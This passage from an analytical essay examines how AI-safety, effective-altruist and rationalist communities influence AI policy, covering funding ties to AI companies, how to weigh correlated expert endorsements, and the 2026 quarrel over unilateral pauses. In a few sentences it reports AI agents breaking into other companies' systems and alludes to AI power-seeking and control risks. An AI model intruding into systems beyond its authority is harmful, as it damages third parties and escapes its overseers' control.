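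Company interest is the explanation that best fits the overall pattern. Britain got voluntary testing, California got disclosure rules, and the White House got promises from companies. In these three cases, none of the proposals that would have burdened companies most has become law: a pause, limits on the growth of models, a duty to be able to shut them down, and heavy fines. The communities seem to succeed when leading companies can accept their proposals. This suggests that the communities have much less influence on decisions than on what people discuss. It doesn't mean that they work for the companies, since OpenAI opposed SB 1047.

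The communities' influence is also not evidence that they are right. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues that this much official concern needs an equally strong argument, and that the case for expecting AI systems to seek power is not yet strong enough. The paper disputes one route to catastrophe, so it is less relevant to the rules against AI-assisted weapons or cyberattacks that SB 53 also contains.

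### The charge that they sped up the race

The most damaging criticism of the communities' influence is that they helped to create the AI race they now want governments to slow down. They introduced founders to investors, put money into DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and trained people who went to work there. Sam Altman, who as head of OpenAI was in a position to know, wrote on Twitter in February 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, partly by getting many people interested in it.

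The argument about Open Philanthropy's grant depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. The person on the funder's side who reviewed the correspondence thought OpenAI would almost certainly have started anyway, but would probably have had to raise money from investors sooner. A critic replied that this kind of research is like drawing balls from an urn. Suppose each experiment costs $1 million and has a 1 per cent chance of producing a breakthrough. The $30 million grant would then pay for 30 experiments, with a 26 per cent chance of at least one breakthrough (1 − 0.99³⁰). If OpenAI could already afford 100 experiments, the grant would raise its chance from 63 to 73 per cent. If it could draw on the whole $1 billion its founders had pledged, the grant would add almost nothing.

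Open Philanthropy's own reasons for the grant also suggest that it mattered. It hoped that a close tie with a leading company would raise the "profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. The company can gain legitimacy too, because support from a foundation that fears AI can help it recruit people who share that fear. Karnofsky has since accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, because it leaves people less time to prepare.

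Defenders answer that somebody would have built these systems anyway, and that it is better for some of the builders to take the danger seriously. The first claim is convincing about the present pace, because commercial funding was far larger than the grants by 2023. It is less convincing about the early years, when few investors wanted to fund AGI and modest support could have mattered more. The second claim depends on whether worried insiders make their companies more careful. They have set up safety teams and developed tests that governments now use, but they have also built some of the most powerful models.

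The same ties may have limited what the communities ask of governments. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, has written that many effective altruist institutions will not fund public campaigns for one because they fear losing influence with AI companies. Andrea Miotti, then at the AI safety firm Conjecture, said in 2023 that this part of the movement had become "very subservient to the AI companies". Some in the movement supported SB 1047 even though OpenAI opposed it, which is evidence against such a sweeping claim. But a funder that values access to a company has a reason to prefer policies the company will accept.

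## What each description should change in the verdict

A funder's motives for preferring mild policies do not show whether mild policies are best. The same limit applies to every description of these communities. "Religion", "cult" and "political project" describe the people making a claim, but an official deciding on a law needs to know whether the claim is true.

### When the source of a claim matters

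The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim merely because of where it came from. The Blog of the APA's *Why the genetic fallacy is not a fallacy* (2021) gives the example of arguing against smoking bans because Nazi Germany had them, when smoking would be just as harmful if the Nazi party had never existed.

Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, explains why a bad source does little to show that a claim is false. A magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. Someone who learns that a belief came from the toy loses a reason to hold it but gains no reason to believe the opposite. Only a source that is wrong more often than chance would provide such a reason, and those sources are rare. A critic who shows that people fear AI because of their friends or their salaries has therefore not shown that AI is safe.

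How a belief arose matters much more when an argument relies on who holds it. People sometimes say that so many clever researchers would not worry about AI without good reason. Klement points out that a critic can fairly answer this with a better explanation of the agreement, such as pressure to conform. That defeats the argument from agreement but doesn't weaken any other argument for the same conclusion.

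Yudkowsky takes a similar view in *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences. The chemist Kekulé first saw the ring structure of benzene in a dream, but that no longer matters because experiments have confirmed the structure. Yudkowsky thinks people need to consider a claim's source when the evidence is less clear. By this rule, it matters a great deal who came up with a 20 per cent chance of extinction, but it hardly matters who first warned that AI agents might break into other companies' systems, because agents have now done so.

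An official should give a group's word less weight if its members rely on the same sources, gain from what they say or punish people who disagree. An employee with shares in an AI company has more reason to call its models safe than dangerous, although frightening claims can also make a product sound powerful. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that the movement has grown too close to AI companies. If so, officials should be more suspicious when it recommends something the companies would like than when it warns about them.

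Punishing dissent hides evidence. Suppose 50 researchers accept a claim and 50 reject it, but 40 of those who reject it keep quiet because they fear losing a grant. An outsider hears from 50 researchers in favour and 10 against, and mistakes an even split for 83 per cent agreement.

### What ten endorsements are worth

Suppose an official thinks a claim about AI has a 10 per cent chance of being true, which is odds of 1 to 9. Ten experts then endorse it. Each is twice as likely to endorse the claim if it is true as if it is false, so one endorsement doubles the odds. If the experts formed their views independently, the odds double ten times, to 1,024 to 9, and the official should be about 99 per cent sure. If they all copied one source, the ten endorsements count as one, and the odds rise to 2 to 9, or about 18 per cent.

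Most groups of experts fall somewhere between these extremes. *Tell Me Why* (Srinivasan, Karger and colleagues, 2025) works out how to combine opinions that partly overlap, assuming the evidence is normally distributed and every pair of experts overlaps equally. It measures evidence by the logarithm of the odds, so independent pieces add up. If the correlation between any two experts is r, each of n opinions gets a weight of 1/(1 + (n − 1)r), and together they count as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent opinions. For ten experts with a correlation of 0.5, this is 10/5.5, or about 1.8. The odds rise by a factor of 2^1.8, or about 3.5, and the official should be about 28 per cent sure.

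| Correlation between experts | Ten experts count as | Belief after ten endorsements | Highest belief that more endorsements could produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99% | Close to 100% |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 81% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 28% | 31% |
| 1 | 1 | 18% | 18% |

The last column follows from a limit given in *The Phases of Hierarchy* (2026), which is that a group, however large, never counts as more than 1/r independent voices. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand experts count as fewer than two independent ones. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, had already found that such limits tend to be "remarkably low". Adding one wholly independent expert to the original ten would raise the official's belief from 28 to 44 per cent, far more than adding any number of people from the same circle could.

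In the model used in *Bridging Dependence* (2026), each voter follows an opinion leader with a fixed probability and otherwise judges alone. Two voters share a source only when both follow the leader, so the correlation between them is the square of that probability. Each voter would have to follow the leader about 71 per cent of the time to produce a correlation of 0.5, and 32 per cent of the time to produce one of 0.1. Nobody knows the correlation between people's opinions about AI risk. It is presumably higher for the chance of extinction, where people have little to rely on except one another's arguments, than for whether a model passed a test.

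The average correlation can also mislead. *The Phases of Hierarchy* describes a group whose members all copy one signal on some occasions and judge independently on others. On the independent occasions, a larger group's majority is more reliable, even if the average correlation is high. The official therefore has to find out where this particular claim came from.

The obvious way to avoid counting the same evidence twice is to ask the experts for their reasons. In the model, Srinivasan and colleagues show that people learn more from the same group when explanations let them identify what they have already counted. Rationalists have an advantage here because they write such long explanations that a reader can see when two posts depend on the same argument by Bostrom. The reader couldn't see this if each author had only given a probability.

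### How much agreement comes from outside

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, considers how a layperson can choose between experts who disagree. One of his examples is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so their number adds no evidence beyond his word. LessWrong's members argue with Yudkowsky too often to fit this example. They are closer to another group Goldman describes, followers who take their opinions from a small elite. *It’s been a rough few months, hasn’t it?*, a long self-criticism on the EA Forum, similarly objects that effective altruism puts great emphasis on the intelligence of its "thought-leaders". It adds that effective altruists work hard on individual biases but pay little attention to how a group comes to believe things.

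Some people outside the network share its fears. Geoffrey Hinton reached his view after a career building neural networks, and Pope Leo has his own reasons for wanting restraint. Neither is completely independent, since both will have met arguments that these communities helped to spread. But they have different training, employers and loyalties, so their agreement should count for more than that of another graduate of the same fellowship.

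But outsiders often agree with only part of the claim. *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025) sets out the position of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which takes the long-term risks of powerful AI seriously but wants attention to move away from AGI and "longtermist abstractions". An official can count the group as an independent voice for holding AI companies to account, but not as support for any estimate of the chance of extinction. Outside support is usually strongest for the claim that powerful AI could do great harm and weakest for the precise forecasts.

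### What each description predicts and recommends

| Description | What members should do if it is true | What officials should do about it |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic community | Change their views when good evidence changes | Pay outsiders to test its claims |
| Secular religion | Keep central beliefs whatever happens | Scrutinise claims that members hold against the evidence |
| High-demand group | Cut off or punish people who disagree | Protect members and people who complain |
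| Shared ideology | Let common values decide questions that look factual | Separate the facts from the values, and let the public debate the values |
| Political project | Choose messages and allies for their advantage | Require disclosure of money and consult rivals |

None of these remedies involves ignoring the communities, and most are worth adopting even if the description is only partly true. For example, an official can ask who pays an adviser's salary without first settling whether effective altruism is a political project.

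Outside testing is the most useful way to check claims about AI, but also the hardest to arrange. Transformer reports that training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars. Only the developers have full access to the best models, so a university needs a developer's permission to check a safety claim. Governments would therefore have to fund the testers and give them a right of access.

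Scrutinising "religious" beliefs is harder than it sounds, because there is not yet strong evidence for or against many claims about superintelligence. Officials can at least ask members to say in advance what would change their minds. The cult description is a good reason to help people leave an abusive group house, but it has the least bearing on AI policy and is no reason to vote for or against an AI bill.

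Describing the communities as an ideology matters most when a technical recommendation depends on a moral view. Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, has argued in AI Frontiers, the magazine that published Williams, that utilitarians at AI companies might risk human extinction to create a universe full of blissful AIs. Whether an AI can feel bliss is partly a scientific question, but a company's staff have no special authority on the moral question of whether such a future would make up for the loss of humanity.

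### How members behave

The best recent evidence comes from a quarrel over whether people who fear AI should help to build it. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA*, posted on LessWrong on 31 October 2026, describes two plans. Plan A is a global pause in AI development, ideally lasting decades. Under Plan C, for use if the world cannot agree on a pause, the companies that take the danger seriously would pause together for as long as their lead allowed. They would use the time to make very advanced AI safe, then release it just before their less careful rivals caught up.

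Alexander prefers Plan A but wants to keep Plan C available. He therefore attacks SURA ("stop unilaterally and raise awareness"), the view that worried employees must resign and worried companies must stop, whatever others do. He thinks this would rule out Plan C and make a global pause hardly more likely.

Other members answered within days. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, agrees that a global pause will probably not happen, but thinks people who resign and raise the alarm do help. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, complains that Alexander attacked a weak version of a unilateral pause. In Irving's stronger version, a company would stop training more capable models, move its staff to safety research and products, and start again if nobody followed its example.

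Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, joined in a few weeks later with *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Alexander has been one of his heroes since he was a teenager, but Buterin calls Plan C the exact opposite of the ethics he learned from him. Alexander used to praise methods, such as honest debate, that work better for people who are right than for people who are wrong. But any company that believes it is the good one can race ahead, whether or not it is right. Buterin thinks the Bay Area's AI thinkers have moved from "large-coalition" to "small-coalition" thinking.

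Irving's reply to Alexander's post received 438 points on LessWrong, not far behind the post's 515. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, expresses deep distaste for Alexander's position but insists that "The strongest argument must win, not the loudest." A high-demand group would be unlikely to tolerate such open disagreement. But criticising a famous blogger is less risky than criticising one's funder, so the quarrel does not show that all dissent is safe.

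The quarrel is weaker evidence against the religious description, because religions split too. Much of it concerns practical matters, such as whether companies would honour a conditional promise to pause. But Mowshowitz also treats building something that might kill everyone as wrong in itself, a claim no forecast could settle. The quarrel also doesn't test the belief that superintelligence could be very dangerous, because the main participants all accept it.

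Members stayed interested in AI after the FTX collapse and the 2024 funding cuts, which counts against the idea that they believed in the danger for the sake of the grants. This doesn't show whether they are more like sincere researchers or religious believers, since both would have carried on. MacAskill thinks the FTX scandal did change how members present themselves, and writes in *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* (2025) that much of the movement adopted a "PR mentality" afterwards.

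*The soul of EA is in trouble*, another post on the EA Forum, describes a "tidal wave" of former effective altruists who now call themselves only people working on AI safety, and who are building organisations and political alliances too large for a niche philosophy. One would expect this from a political project, but also from sensible people who thought the danger was urgent and the label was putting others off. The post gives an impression rather than a count. In either case, an official cannot rely on labels to find out who is connected to whom, so disclosure of funding matters more.

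Members have admitted some errors. According to Alexander, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was very unlikely until about 2023, when ChatGPT alarmed the public. They then decided they had been too pessimistic and put more effort into pursuing a pause. That change of mind was about tactics. Their expectations about the speed of AI progress have mostly been right, so nobody has seen how they would react to a long period without any.

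Their treatment of outside sceptics is mixed. In autumn 2026 Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker, who doubts that AI is as dangerous as they say, to a public debate. Pinker declined but published his arguments in an open letter and invited a reply. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) agreed to answer them but called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". People protecting a doctrine might have ignored Pinker, but a less famous sceptic may not want to argue on those terms.

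### Three essays from autumn 2026

Gyges (2026), in *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California*, argues from the private lives of a few people to the conclusion that "These people shouldn’t make policy." The argument has three steps:

1. The intellectual centre of AI safety is a disreputable group in Berkeley.
2. Everyone else in the field is in effect a "smokescreen" for that group and its ideas.
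3. Nobody in the field should therefore make policy.

Even if the first step were true, the argument would still depend mostly on the second. Gyges supports the second step with evidence that Yudkowsky has influenced many important people, for example by introducing DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel. But people can take an idea from someone and then test it, change it or reject part of it. Gyges also treats denials of Yudkowsky's influence as part of a pattern of concealment. Researchers therefore seem to confirm the theory whether they admit the influence or deny it, and it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

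The conclusion also depends on a link between private conduct and bad advice. A safety test that an outsider can repeat gives the same result whoever designed it. The essay itself quotes an OpenAI employee who mocks Yudkowsky's circle and still takes his ideas seriously. It would be fairer to read Gyges as making a point about public office, not about truth. Voters can reasonably expect good character from people with power over them, but that would be a reason to examine each candidate for a post, not to disqualify a whole field.

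Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, combines a similar argument with a much better one. Greenwood imagines a government that ignores the danger of drones hitting passenger jets and pays young eccentrics to worry about superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and fly drones. The comparison works only if superintelligence is as far-fetched as the dogs, which is the question in dispute. Greenwood's better point is that the imaginary safety researchers live in the same houses and go to the same parties as the drone companies' staff. Even people with conventional opinions would find it hard to fail a friend's product. Rules on conflicts of interest could address this without anyone judging who is weird.

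Venkatesh Rao, who has blogged alongside the rationalists for nearly twenty years and has many friends among them, is more careful in *EA Safety* (2026). He uses "EA formation" for everyone whose thinking these ideas have shaped, from philanthropists to parts of the AI industry, whatever they call themselves. In his view, its members combine very abstract moral reasoning with a strong urge to act on the results. They are good at questioning estimates within a model but bad at questioning the model itself. A forecaster may lower a probability from 80 to 60 per cent without ever asking who decided which outcomes count, or whether people in another tradition can see something the model leaves out.

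Suppose a model gives a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, and its author thinks there is an even chance that the approach is wrong. If a rival approach gives 1 per cent, the average is 10.5 per cent. The author cannot work this out without the rival's figure, which people who consult only one another may never hear. Rao would add that some objections cannot be turned into a figure.

Rao's diagnosis is too sweeping in places. Greaves and MacAskill express doubt about a model when they openly discuss whether their method breaks down for tiny probabilities. Safety researchers run many experiments, so "low-empiricism" no longer describes much of their work. And because Rao's term covers people who reject the label, it can be applied to almost anyone, much like TESCREAL.

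These objections don't undermine Rao's remedy, which is checks and balances on a group whose power is growing. Any group with that much influence needs them, even one that is right. An official who followed Gyges would throw away test results because of who produced them, while one who followed Rao would keep the results and bring in other people to help decide what to test and which harms matter.

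### Whether they were early and right

Defenders' strong reply to all these descriptions is that the communities saw what was coming when most experts did not. In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a conference in Puerto Rico. According to a schedule that Gyges reproduces, it had sessions on when human-level AI might arrive and on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction. Neither OpenAI nor the transformer, the design behind today's language models, existed yet. To show the change since then, Buterin notes that people were dealing with chatbots in 2024 and proving the Riemann hypothesis in 2026.

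Some former sceptics now concede that they were wrong to dismiss the subject. More recently, at the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, two forecasters from this milieu, made predictions about AI in 2025. Their predictions were very accurate, except that they greatly underestimated how much AI companies would earn.

Past accuracy is one of the best kinds of evidence a layperson can have about an expert, and Goldman includes it in his list. It deserves more weight here than the experts' parties or songs. But several objections limit what it can show.

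Successful predictions are easier to remember than failed ones. Bostrom and Yudkowsky came out of the Extropian movement, whose forecasts have a much worse record. Fear of intelligent machines was also already familiar from films such as *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968) and *The Terminator* (1984). Defenders can fairly answer that film-makers did not tell anyone to change career because the machines were coming soon. But the members who did change career were mostly making the same bet for the same reasons. By the arithmetic of the ten experts, their success should count as a few correct predictions at most, however many people shared them.

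Another objection is that they helped to make the prediction come true, and so deserve less credit for foresight. This applies to the people who found money for DeepMind and OpenAI, and much less to those who only wrote about the danger.

The most important objection is that they have been right mainly about how fast AI would improve. This should make an official take their next forecast of AI's abilities seriously, even if it sounds absurd. The agents' break-ins also support some of their warnings about control. But a system can be very capable without killing everyone, and the prediction that one will do so remains untested. Their record helps even less with choosing a policy. Alexander and Mowshowitz both took AI seriously long before most people did, and they now disagree about whether a worried engineer should stay at an AI company or resign.
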